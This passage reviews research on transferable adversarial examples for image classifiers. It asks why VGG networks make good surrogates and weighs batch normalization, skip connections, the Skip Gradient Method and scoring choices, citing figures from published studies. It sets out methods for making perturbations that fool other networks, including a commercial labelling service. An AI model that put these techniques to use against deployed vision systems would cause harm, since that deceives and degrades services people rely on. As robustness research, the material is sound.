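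Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' results favour VGG. They single out VGG-19, whose pattern changed the labels of more than 53% of the images on every other network. But VGG-16's pattern did slightly better than VGG-19's on two networks outside the VGG family, GoogLeNet (56.5% against 53.6%) and ResNet-152 (63.4% against 58.0%). ResNet-152's pattern transferred best to GoogLeNet, where it reached 50.5%. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses a different construction, and there a pattern from VGG-19 generalized better than those from VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

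Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) found no such advantage for VGG in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They trained each pattern, with the same budget of 10, to make its network classify images as "sea lion", then counted how often it caused any misclassification by the other networks.

| Surrogate | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
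| AlexNet | – | 54.8% | 47.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 53.3% | – | 34.9% |
| VGG-16 | 53.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| VGG-19 | 53.7% | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 54.5% | 42.4% | – |

The two VGGs do no better than ResNet-152 here, and AlexNet beats both VGGs by more than ten points against GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The studies may disagree because their patterns were made for different purposes. A pattern that only has to cause errors can exploit any weakness, but one that has to look like a sea lion to VGG may depend more on how VGG recognises sea lions. Both tables also use only one pattern per network. Testing a pattern on thousands of images measures its effect precisely, but not how much the results would differ for a second pattern from the same network.

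*Fast Feature Fool* (2017) makes universal perturbations without training images by driving up the activity of the convolutional layers. On GoogLeNet, the pattern from VGG-F changed 38.6% of labels, compared with 34.3% for VGG-16 and 30.7% for VGG-19. Despite its name, VGG-F is an eight-layer network much closer to AlexNet. The simpler network's pattern again transferred best, but the method also worked far better on VGG-F itself, fooling it on 81.6% of images, compared with 47.1% for VGG-16. VGG-16's pattern therefore kept nearly three quarters of its success on GoogLeNet, while VGG-F's kept less than half.

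### Targeted attacks

Su and colleagues found that VGG led in targeted attacks too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, had earlier found no sign of this. They attacked plain VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets with 100 steps of the Adam optimizer and no fixed limit on the size of the change. The typical change was about 23 levels per pixel, more than the usual maximum of 16. Even so, the other networks gave targeted images made on VGG-16 the chosen label only 1% or 2% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for images made on the other surrogates. With 100 test images, these rates amount to a few images each, too few to rank the surrogates.

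Liu and colleagues submitted targeted adversarial images generated with VGG-16 to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. Clarifai gave 57% of the images labels unrelated to the true one, but gave only 2% labels close to the target label.

The early experiments may have stopped too soon. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, showed that simple targeted attacks transfer surprisingly well if they run for enough iterations. The usual loss is also a poor choice for such long runs, as Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, explain. Let Wᵢ be the weights that turn the surrogate's final features φ into the score for class i, pᵢ the probability of that class, and t the chosen class. Then the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

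> ∂J/∂φ = Σᵢ pᵢ · (Wᵢ − Wₜ)

The term for i = t is zero, and every other term is multiplied by pᵢ. As the attack succeeds on the surrogate, the probabilities of all the other classes approach zero, and so does the gradient. With only one competing class, if t's score is higher by a margin m, the competitor's probability is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about 0.25% at a margin of 6 and 0.0000002% at a margin of 20. The attack therefore stalls once the surrogate is confident, even though a larger margin would help the image cross the decision boundaries of other networks. Zhao, Liu and Larson avoid this by maximising the score zₜ directly, because its gradient doesn't fade.

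Rankings from short cross-entropy attacks may therefore partly reflect how soon the attack stalls on each surrogate. But longer attacks don't seem to make VGG a strong surrogate. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, the direct-score attack from VGG-16 appears to have produced the chosen label on only about 12%, 14% and 1% of images for the three other networks. This is weak evidence about plain VGG, because they used the batch-normalized version, which also did badly in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' untargeted experiments.

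Targeted universal perturbations transfer even less. In the sea lion experiment, the VGG patterns made AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 classify at most 0.03% of images as "sea lion", while the ResNet-152 pattern made VGG-16 do so for 1.6%. The rates between the two VGGs were 13.7% and 44.5%, so a study that grouped VGG targets with the others could report fairly high targeted transfer from VGG even though almost none of it was to other architectures.

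### How scoring changes the ranking

Same-family targets also distort the average success rates of untargeted attacks. I-FGSM examples made on VGG-13-BN fooled the ResNets and DenseNets 16.3% of the time on average. Adding VGG-16-BN to the targets raises the average to 31.2%.

Testing surrogates on related networks can also put VGG at a disadvantage. Three of the five networks that Liu and colleagues tested are ResNets, so ResNet surrogates are often attacking networks from their own family. In the untargeted version of the experiment, images from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, compared with 82% for images from ResNet-152 and 79% for those from ResNet-101. On GoogLeNet, which is related to neither family, VGG-16 reached 95% and the ResNets between 82% and 89%. VGG-16 therefore looks no better than a ResNet on the ResNet targets only because the ResNet surrogates are related to those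 targets. However, all these rates are high, and perturbations this large leave little room for surrogates to differ.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count images that failed to fool the surrogate. Su and colleagues include them. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) leaves them out, as Ravikumar and colleagues do. Suppose 70% of images fool one surrogate and 60% of those transfer, while all images fool another and 50% of those transfer. The first surrogate has the higher transfer rate if only successful images count (60% to 50%), but the lower rate if all images count (42% to 50%). Leaving out the failures makes sense for an attacker who has many photographs and can send only those that fool the surrogate.

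The choice of photographs matters in a similar way. Liu, Rozsa and Wu, Zhu and their colleagues all used only photographs that every network in the experiment labels correctly. Wang, Ge and colleagues' formula for the success rate counts every wrong answer on the perturbed images, including any the target would have given without the perturbation. One of their targets, a network trained to resist attacks, misclassified about 40% of the images under most of the gradient-based attacks, including weak ones, which suggests that many of these errors were ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes are the same for every surrogate, so they can't reverse a ranking on a single target, but they make the surrogates look more alike.

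Differences in image size are easier to control. Rozsa and colleagues briefly retrained AlexNet on 224 × 224 images, the size their other networks take. Wang, Ge and colleagues shrank all their photographs from 299 to 224 pixels.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue a more basic objection in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, that untargeted attacks with changes as large as the usual budget of 16 may simply damage the image, so that networks fail for reasons unrelated to any shared weakness. They tested seven attacks from ResNet-50 on ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network) and two transformers, using 500 photographs that all the networks label correctly. The best average transfer rate was 71.9% at a budget of 16 but only 14.3% at a budget of 4. When the attacks had to produce a chosen label, the best average was 11.7% at 16 and 0.3% at 4.

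The same experiments show that a large perturbation isn't enough for an attack to transfer. At a budget of 16, ordinary PGD from ResNet-50 fooled the three other networks only 6.2% of the time on average. PGD from a Swin transformer trained to resist attacks averaged 78.5%, with ResNet-50 added to the targets. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to the same amount, so the difference came from the pattern of the changes, which the surrogate determined.

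Wang, Zheng and colleagues didn't test VGG, but their objection applies to the main evidence for VGG, since Su and colleagues ran I-FGSM with even larger budgets. VGG might have led there because its perturbations do more general damage at that size. If so, its lead could shrink or disappear at a budget of 4, though this wouldn't matter to an attacker who can make large changes. None of the studies here compares plain VGG with a ResNet or DenseNet on ImageNet at a fixed budget that small.

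## Whether the absence of batch normalization explains it

Su and colleagues, like Petrov and Hospedales, used plain VGG and found it an excellent surrogate, while Wu, Zhu and colleagues used VGG-BN and found it a poor one. Both results would make sense if plain VGG is a strong surrogate because it lacks batch normalization.

The same idea raises a doubt about the favourable studies. ResNets, DenseNets and most Inception networks have batch normalization, so these studies usually compared plain VGG with surrogates that had it. Attacks made on VGG may have transferred better because of its design, or only because batch normalization weakened the other surrogates. Separating these possibilities requires testing at least two designs, each with and without batch normalization. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and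 Kweon, 2020) made that comparison with VGG and ResNet.

### Batch normalization and direct attacks

The first evidence that batch normalization makes networks easier to fool came from direct attacks, in which the attacker uses the gradients of the target network. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, used VGG for most of their tests because its design predates batch normalization, so they could add or remove the layers without changing the rest of the network. On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer VGG labelled 88.7% of ordinary test images correctly with batch normalization and 87.9% without it. After 20 steps of PGD, accuracy was 35.7% with batch normalization and 52.9% without it. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, adding a single batch-normalization layer cut accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9% and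 left accuracy on unaltered digits almost unchanged.

Galloway and colleagues argue that batch normalization layers discard useful information. Normalization gives every channel the same mean and variance over a batch, which makes it harder for the network to preserve how far apart two images are. An image that is easy to classify may then end up as close to a decision boundary as an ambiguous one. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute the vulnerability to the fixed averages that replace the batch statistics after training. Adversarial images shift the inputs to these layers, so the averages no longer match them. When Awais and colleagues computed the mean and variance from the batch of test images instead, the extra vulnerability disappeared.

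Benz and colleagues found the same weakness in both of their designs on ImageNet. The table gives percent accuracy, first on ordinary photographs and then under a PGD attack that limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Network | Ordinary, without BN | Ordinary, with BN | Attacked, without BN | Attacked, with BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 15.6 | 6.0 |
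| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 74.2 | 16.5 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 30.4 | 16.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 28.0 | 19.5 |

The effect does not require normalizing over a batch. Layer, group and instance normalization compute their averages within a single image, and they also made ResNet-50 easier to fool, lowering its accuracy under attack to 17.4%, 20.3% and 13.7% respectively.

This evidence concerns how easily a network can be fooled, not how well its adversarial images fool other networks. The two may be related, though. In the comparisons by Rozsa and colleagues and by Su and colleagues, networks that needed larger perturbations to be fooled tended to be better surrogates, and batch normalization reduces the perturbation needed.

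### Local input gradient similarity

Benz and colleagues also wanted to know what batch normalization does to the gradients an attacker relies on. They introduced a measure called local input gradient similarity, or LIGS, which compares the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy:

> LIGS = E[ ∇ₓJ(x, y) · ∇ₓJ(x + ν, y) / ( ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖ · ‖∇ₓJ(x + ν, y)‖ ) ]

Here ν is a small perturbation, and E is the average over images and perturbations. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Whatever their lengths, it equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If an image had only two pixels and its gradient changed from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. By default, ν was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, about 2.5 levels out of 255.

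The LIGS of a ResNet-18 fell as the network trained on CIFAR-10, and it was much lower with batch normalization than without throughout training. The same gap appeared in ResNets on ImageNet and in tests where ν was uniform noise or an adversarial perturbation. Changing the network's width or depth, the optimizer, or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had little effect on the final LIGS.

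A low LIGS also helps explain an odd result with FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, VGG-16 kept an accuracy of 51.3% with batch normalization and only 23.3% without it, so the normalized network looked more robust in this test. Iterated attacks, however, fooled the normalized network more often than the unnormalized one. When LIGS is low, the gradient changes direction over a short distance, so FGSM's single step goes partly the wrong way, whereas an iterated attack can correct its course.

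To check that LIGS matters, Benz and colleagues trained networks to keep it high. Accuracy under attack rose by a large margin, with little loss on ordinary images. They interpret LIGS as a measure of how much a network relies on robust features, which are predictive patterns that survive small perturbations. However, their main curves are for ResNets, so those curves don't show whether plain VGG has a higher LIGS than an ordinary ResNet, the comparison that matters for choosing a surrogate.

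### Two designs, with and without batch normalization

Benz and colleagues tested transfer on ImageNet by making untargeted adversarial images on VGG-19 and ResNet-50, each with and without batch normalization, and submitting them to six networks. With I-FGSM, removing batch normalization raised the average success rate from 51.3% to 64.5% for VGG-19 and from 74.2% to 90.3% for ResNet-50.

Those averages include targets from the surrogates' own families. Each batch-normalized surrogate fooled the target with the same name 100% of the time, so the two were almost certainly the same network. This inflates the normalized surrogates' averages and makes the benefit of removing batch normalization look smaller than it is. The table gives the I-FGSM transfer rates, in percent, for the three targets that belong to neither family.

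| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 | Inception-v3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 with BN | 49.5 | 58.8 | 20.1 | 42.8 |
| VGG-19 without BN | 65.7 | 77.6 | 32.1 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50 with BN | 80.1 | 73.4 | 34.2 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-50 without BN | 94.3 | 94.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |

Removing batch normalization adds 15.7 points to VGG-19's mean and 24.4 to ResNet-50's. Changing the design from VGG to ResNet adds 19.8 points if both networks have batch normalization and 28.5 if neither does. ResNet-50 is the better surrogate in both cases, on all three targets. Higher accuracy can't explain its lead without batch normalization, because ResNet-50 then scores 71.6% on ordinary photographs and plain VGG-19 scores 72.4%.

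The usual comparison, between a plain VGG and an ordinary ResNet, changes both batch normalization and architecture. The lack of batch normalization helps VGG as a surrogate, but its architecture hurts it, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving means of 58.5% and 62.6%.

The four surrogates rank in the same order by quality as surrogates and by accuracy under the attack that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, where accuracy ranges from 6.9% for VGG-19 with batch normalization to 28.0% for ResNet-50 without it. This fits the idea that networks that are harder to fool make better surrogates. But with only four networks, the two rankings could easily match by chance, and the order does not hold under a PGD attack that may change each pixel by one level, where all four score below 3%.

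Benz and colleagues repeated the test with three variants of I-FGSM. MI-FGSM adds momentum. DI-FGSM (diverse inputs) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. TI-FGSM (translation-invariant) smooths the gradient so that the perturbation also works on slightly shifted copies of the image. The means over the same three targets are:

| Attack | VGG-19 with BN | VGG-19 without BN | ResNet-50 with BN | ResNet-50 without BN |
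|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.4 | 69.2 | 74.2 | 90.0 |
| DI-FGSM | 57.4 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 96.1 |
| TI-FGSM | 53.1 | 63.6 | 66.6 | 89.3 |

The order of the surrogates never changes. Surrogates without batch normalization did better than their counterparts with it in 39 of 40 comparisons, counting every target except the surrogate's own architecture. The exception is DI-FGSM from ResNet-50 to VGG-19, where the rate was 96.9% with batch normalization and 95.8% without.

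### Which targets favour the ResNet

These means may be unfair to VGG, because DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 have skip connections, like ResNet-50 but unlike VGG. Inception-v3 has none. On that target alone, plain VGG-19 and the ordinary ResNet-50 nearly tie under I-FGSM, at 32.1% and 34.2%. They are also close under MI-FGSM (47.5% and 50.7%) and TI-FGSM (40.9% and 40.3%). They differ clearly only under DI-FGSM (37.4% and 59.8%), whose random resizing added 25.6 points to ResNet-50's I-FGSM rate and 5.3 to VGG-19's.

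MobileNetV2 doesn't fit the objection well. It has skip connections, yet I-FGSM examples made on plain VGG-19 fooled it more often than those made on the ordinary ResNet-50 (77.6% against 73.4%). ResNet-50's higher mean under that attack therefore comes almost entirely from DenseNet-121, where it leads by 14.4 points. Either DenseNet's skip connections resemble ResNet's in some way that MobileNetV2's don't, or DenseNet and ResNet have something else in common.

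VGG-19 also does worse than ResNet-50 when the two surrogates are alike in normalization. In attacks on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 beats VGG-19 by 34.2% to 20.1% when both have batch normalization, and by 72.1% to 32.1% when neither does. These results do not suggest that VGG's design is itself an advantage.

Batch normalization can explain why plain VGG keeps up with ordinary networks that are newer and more accurate, and sometimes beats them. It also partly explains why VGG-BN does poorly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that VGG-16-BN trailed ResNet-101 by 30 points when attacking DenseNet-121. Benz and colleagues' normalized VGG-19 trailed ResNet-50 by nearly as much on the same target, and removing batch normalization closed about half of the gap. A plain VGG would probably have done better in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' experiment too, but it might still have lost to the ResNets on the DenseNet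 targets.

Su and colleagues reported a clear lead for VGG on targets from every family, which needs a further explanation. Their larger perturbations may have helped. Some of the lead could also come from the weights, since they very likely used the Oxford weights, whereas Benz and colleagues tested PyTorch weights from a new training run.

VGG's reputation may also owe something to convenience. Trained VGGs without batch normalization can be downloaded, whereas Benz and colleagues had to train their own ResNet-50 without it. Attackers choosing among the standard networks would therefore find that the good surrogates without batch normalization were mainly VGGs, and could easily credit VGG's design rather than the lack of batch normalization.

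### Transfer between VGGs

Galloway and colleagues had already run a small transfer experiment using only VGG networks. They made untargeted adversarial images on VGG-11, with and without batch normalization, using ten steps of the basic iterative method. Together, the steps could change each pixel by at most about 3 levels out of 255, far below the usual budget of 16. The table shows each target's remaining accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means a better surrogate.

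| Target | Images from plain VGG-11 | Images from VGG-11-BN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, plain | 37.8 | 58.2 |
| VGG-13-BN | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| VGG-16, plain | 43.8 | 61.6 |
| VGG-16-BN | 49.6 | 54.1 |
| VGG-19, plain | 47.9 | 64.4 |
| VGG-19-BN | 53.8 | 58.7 |

Plain VGG-11 was the better surrogate for all six targets, by 16.5 to 20.4 points on the plain targets and 2.1 to 4.9 on the normalized ones. The benefit of leaving out batch normalization is therefore not limited to large perturbations, though it seems to be smaller when the target has batch normalization. The targets that Benz and colleagues used all normally have it, except VGG-19, and their VGG-19 was evidently the normalized version. Those targets should have suited a normalized surrogate, but it still did worse than the plain one.

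A third result for VGG comes from an experiment in which Benz and colleagues altered an image from one class, with no limit on the size of the change, until the last hidden layer of a VGG-16 responded as it did to an image from another class. They then checked whether other versions of VGG-16 assigned the altered image to that second class. Images made on the plain version succeeded on the batch-normalized one 75.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% in the opposite direction. On versions with layer, group or instance normalization, the plain network's images succeeded 66.1% to 79.4% of the time, and the batch-normalized network's 50.4% to 59.4%. This is in effect a targeted attack, so the plain network's advantage extends beyond untargeted attacks, at least within the VGG family.

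Batch normalization in the target also matters. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports that targeted perturbations made with DenseNets and ResNets fool VGG-BN more often than plain VGG, and concludes that batch normalization makes the target more vulnerable. But those surrogates also have batch normalization, so the perturbations may transfer better because both networks have it. Galloway and colleagues' figures support this reading. Plain VGG-19 normally scores 72.4% and VGG-19-BN 74.2%. Compared with those scores, images from VGG-11-BN lowered the plain target's score by about 8 points and the normalized target's by about 15. Images from plain VGG-11 lowered them by about 24 and 20 points, respectively.

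In an apparent counterexample, Ravikumar and colleagues found that PGD images transferred better between SGD-trained copies of VGG-11-BN than between SGD-trained copies of plain VGG-11. This may be because a surrogate that is worse in general can still do well against a target with the same layers.

### Whether training differences could produce the effect

The ImageNet VGG pairs differ in their initial learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, as well as in batch normalization. Galloway et al. and Benz et al. both took the pairs from PyTorch's library. PyTorch's *Image classification reference training scripts* give an initial rate of 0.1 for VGG-BN and 0.01 for plain VGG, because 0.1 is too high without batch normalization. Benz et al. found that a very high initial rate of 0.5 left a network with a lower LIGS at the end of training, so the higher rate for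 VGG-BN could plausibly lower LIGS, as batch normalization does.

It can't be the whole explanation, because the gain from removing batch normalization was larger for ResNet-50, and Benz and colleagues say that they trained the ResNets with one set of parameters. They also list a single learning rate, 0.01, for the VGGs they trained on CIFAR-10. If those are the networks in their CIFAR-10 transfer test, the effect survives there as well. The I-FGSM transfer rates to two targets outside both families were:

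| Surrogate | DenseNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with BN | 81.7% | 28.7% |
| VGG-16 without BN | 98.0% | 39.5% |
| ResNet-18 with BN | 80.0% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-18 without BN | 98.3% | 41.5% |

On these small images, nearly all of the difference comes from batch normalization rather than architecture. The ResNet had a large advantage in the ImageNet experiment, but that experiment compared VGG-19 with a 50-layer ResNet. The CIFAR-10 networks are closer in depth, at 16 and 18 layers, and the rates on DenseNet are too close to 100% to show much of a gap between the architectures.

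A surrogate with batch normalization can also transfer well. Benz and colleagues tested ResNet-50s that had been trained on adversarial images. I-FGSM attacks made on one with batch normalization fooled Inception-v3 96.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 without batch normalization. In a related test on CIFAR-10, batch normalization made no difference to LIGS when the network trained only on adversarial images. The harm from batch normalization therefore seems to depend on what the network learns in ordinary training.

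### Other networks without batch normalization

AlexNet also lacks batch normalization, but it was a worse surrogate than the VGGs in Su and colleagues' comparison. Its low accuracy may be the reason, so a fairer test would use accurate networks without batch normalization.

Researchers first trained deep residual networks without normalization by setting the initial weights carefully, for instance so that each block initially passes its input through almost unchanged (*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, 2022). These networks were less accurate than normalized ones, but later designs caught up. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) reports 89.2% accuracy on ImageNet for NFNet-F4+, which was first trained on a larger dataset. It also reports that networks without normalization do better "under transfer", but this refers to retraining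 a network on a new dataset, not to adversarial images.

Benz and colleagues left the transferability of normalizer-free networks to future work. Comparing a normalizer-free ResNet with a normalized one under the same training recipe could mix the effect of the missing layers with that of overfitting. Batch normalization reduces overfitting, and networks without it tend to overfit on ImageNet unless the training compensates. The same problem may affect Benz and colleagues' own ResNet pair, whose accuracies on ordinary photographs differ by 4.9 points.

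## Whether the absence of skip connections explains it

Plain VGG has no skip connections, unlike ResNets and DenseNets, which could be another reason it works well as a surrogate. Its layers form a single chain, so the gradient has only one route back to the input. In a residual network, the input gradient is a sum over many routes back through the blocks, and some of those routes may matter only to that network. A perturbation computed from the sum would then be partly fitted to the surrogate's architecture.

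### The paths in a residual gradient

Consider three residual blocks in a row. Block i outputs zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(zᵢ₋₁), and its derivative is 1 + Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the derivative of the residual branch fᵢ. The chain rule then gives

> ∂J/∂z₀ = ∂J/∂z₃ · (1 + D₃)(1 + D₂)(1 + D₁)

Multiplying out the brackets produces eight terms:

> 1 + D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₂D₁ + D₃D₁ + D₃D₂ + D₃D₂D₁

Each term is one path. On the path D₃D₁, for example, the gradient passes through the third and first branches and skips the second. (Strictly, each Dᵢ is a matrix and 1 is the identity matrix, so the order of multiplication matters.) Three plain layers, as in VGG, leave only the longest path:

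> ∂J/∂z₀ = ∂J/∂z₃ · D₃D₂D₁

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes a ResNet as a collection of paths of different lengths. Each block doubles the number of paths, so ResNet-18, with eight blocks, has 256, and ResNet-50, with sixteen, has 65,536. In a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 branches, but a path's gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with its length. Most of the gradient therefore comes from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep, which range from shorter than VGG-16's single chain to about twice its length.

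Veit and colleagues also deleted single layers or blocks from trained networks. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting almost any block of the ResNet made no noticeable difference. They conclude that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined.

If that is right, the extra paths should help an attacker. Perturbations computed on several networks at once often transfer better, presumably because each network's peculiarities partly cancel out. When Wu and colleagues ran PGD on ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together, the images fooled Inception-v3 66% of the time, compared with 24%, 27% and 36% for the three networks separately.

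The paths inside one ResNet are not separate networks, though. They share parameters, as Dherin and Munn (2025) point out in *On residual network depth*, so their peculiarities may not cancel. The eight terms add up exactly to the gradient, but the network's output doesn't split into the outputs of eight smaller networks, because applying a non-linear branch to a sum is different from applying it to each part. In Dherin and Munn's series for the output, the terms involving two branches contain only a linear approximation of the later branch. We therefore can't tell from the number of paths whether mixing them helps or harms transfer.

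### The Skip Gradient Method

Wu and colleagues used the basic iterative method, with a budget of 16, to craft examples on ResNet-18 and attack a batch-normalized VGG-19. They compared some of the paths the gradient can take back through the last three ResNet blocks, following either the skip connection or the residual branch at each block. Skipping the last two residual branches raised the transfer rate from 52.52% to 62.10%. The path through all three residual branches gave the lowest success rate.

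Their Skip Gradient Method is a gentler version of the same idea. Each time the gradient passes back through a residual branch, the attacker multiplies it by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1:

> ∂J/∂z₀ = ∂J/∂z₃ · (1 + γD₃)(1 + γD₂)(1 + γD₁)

A path through k branches then has weight γᵏ. Suppose for simplicity that each Dᵢ is the number 0.5. In the ordinary gradient, the path that skips every branch supplies 1/1.5³, or 30%, of the total. With γ = 0.5, it supplies 1/1.25³, or 51%, and the share of the path through all three branches falls from 3.7% to 0.8%. The forward pass stays the same, so the network's predictions don't change, and the method adds no computation.

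Wu and colleagues tried the method with five ResNets and three DenseNets as surrogates and Inception-v3 as the target. Like a ResNet's gradient, a DenseNet's divides into a part that returns directly and a part that goes through the layers in between. They ran ten steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 16 and γ = 0.5. The table gives average transfer rates over five runs on 5,000 photographs.

| Surrogate | Ordinary PGD | With the Skip Gradient Method | Gain (points) |
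|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.23% | 28.92% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.38% | 43.43% | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.80% | 36.71% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 22.98% | 38.38% | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.56% | 44.84% | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.71% | 57.38% | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.90% | 60.45% | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.01% | 65.48% | 29.5 |

The ResNets did even better with stronger decay. At γ = 0.2, ResNet-152's success rate against Inception-v3 rose to 57.22%, and its rate against VGG-19 rose from 45.03% with ordinary PGD to 79.90%. The best γ depended on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target, so an attacker can tune it on any other network they have.

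Some of the branch gradient is still necessary. Transfer got worse when γ fell below about 0.5 on the DenseNets or 0.2 on the ResNets. Wang, Mo and colleagues explain in a longer version of the work, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), that a gradient sent entirely through the skip connections carries very little information about the input.

It is less clear why the method works. Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information, which different networks are more likely to share. Wang, Mo and colleagues computed gradient maps for a DenseNet-121 and found that lowering γ spread the gradient over more of the image. They also prove that some γ below 1 brings the attack closer to the direction that leads away from the natural images of a class. The proof covers only a single residual block with two inputs and two classes,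 and it requires further conditions on the block's derivatives.

### More skip connections, more transfer?

Wu and colleagues also report that surrogates with more skip connections transfer better, both among similar designs and when DenseNets are compared with ResNets. DenseNet-201 has about 30 times as many skip connections as ResNet-152, and its attacks transfer better by 9 points with ordinary PGD and by 21 with the Skip Gradient Method.

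The rest of the ranking is less regular. ResNet-34 has 16 blocks, as many as ResNet-50 and about half as many as ResNet-101, but it beats both with either attack. Wu and colleagues put it in a separate family because the larger ResNets use a different kind of block. Even within families, some differences under ordinary PGD are smaller than the variation between runs. ResNet-101 and ResNet-50 differ by only 0.2 points, as do DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-121.

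Changing the target can reverse the ranking of surrogates. Against VGG-19, existing attacks succeeded significantly less often with ResNet-152 as the surrogate than with ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues suspect that shallow surrogates work better against shallow targets because the networks are more alike. Against three Inception-type networks trained to resist attacks, DenseNet-201 was a better surrogate than ResNet-152 under ordinary PGD. But when Wu and colleagues combined the Skip Gradient Method with TI-FGSM, ResNet-152 was better against all three, with success rates of 44% to 53%, compared with 39% to 47% for DenseNet-201.

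Within each family, a network with more skip connections is also deeper, so depth could explain the trend, though the evidence on depth's effect conflicts. The trend also can't simply be extended to networks without skip connections, because that would make VGG a worse surrogate than any ResNet, contrary to what Su and colleagues found.

### What the method implies for VGG

Wu and colleagues regard skip connections as a weakness that makes transferable attacks easier to find, which is the opposite of what would explain VGG's success. In their experiments, the gradient through the residual branches reduced transfer, and the path through all three branches, the one most like VGG's chain of layers, transferred worst. Since VGG has no skip connections, their results might even suggest that it should be a poor surrogate.

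A VGG layer corresponds to an entire ResNet block, not just its residual branch. The layer has to produce its whole output, while the branch only has to learn a change to the input, which the skip connection carries forward. The block's derivative is 1 + D, where D is the derivative of the branch. The poor transfer of gradients through ResNet branches is therefore weak evidence about how well gradients through VGG layers transfer.

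In fact, any layer whose output has the same shape as its input can be written as a skip connection plus a branch:

> f(z) = z + ( f(z) − z )

*Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method to ordinary convolutions. It splits each filter into a fixed part, which adds up the input channels at each position, and a remainder. Together the two parts compute the original output, but in the backward pass the attacker can weaken the gradient through the remainder. Veit and colleagues note that an ordinary network also splits into many paths if one follows individual neurons instead of layers, although those paths all have the same length. So whether a network has one path or many depends partly on how one describes it.

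Xu and colleagues combined their artificial skip connections with the decay of residual branches and a similar change to the ReLUs, and searched for the best weights. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the transfer rate to Inception-v3 was 23.50% for I-FGSM, 53.16% for the Skip Gradient Method and 83.82% for their method. The 83.82% rate reflects all three changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the artificial skip connections. Xu and colleagues also didn't test that effect on VGG surrogates. They used ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks as surrogates, and VGG-19 only to score candidate weights.

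Wang, Mo and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't require skip connections. The blocks of Inception-v3 have none, but they contain parallel routes with one, two or three convolutions. Multiplying the gradient by γ at every convolution favours the shorter routes. With γ = 0.6, this raised the transfer rate of ten-step PGD from 29.7% to 45.4% on VGG-16 and from 13.8% to 20.8% on ResNet-152. The effect therefore seems to depend on some routes being shorter than others. In VGG, every route from output to pixels goes through the same number of layers, so decaying the gradient at each layer would multiply the whole gradient by a constant. This would leave its sign, and so the perturbation, unchanged.

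The absence of skip connections might still explain VGG's advantage in the studies that favoured it, because they used ordinary gradients, in which a ResNet's residual branches count in full. A plain VGG might beat a ResNet with ordinary gradients but lose to the same ResNet once the attacker reduces γ. Testing this would require running PGD on a plain VGG alongside the ResNets and DenseNets in the table, but Wu and colleagues used VGG only as a target.

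There is also no reason to think that a single chain of layers gives an especially transferable gradient. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using a VGG-19 with batch normalization as the surrogate. Ignoring some of its ReLUs in the backward pass raised the average transfer rate of I-FGSM from 51.5% to 78.4% at a perturbation budget of about 8. The VGG's ordinary gradient evidently contained much that didn't transfer to other networks, even without skip connections.

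### Comparing networks with and without shortcuts

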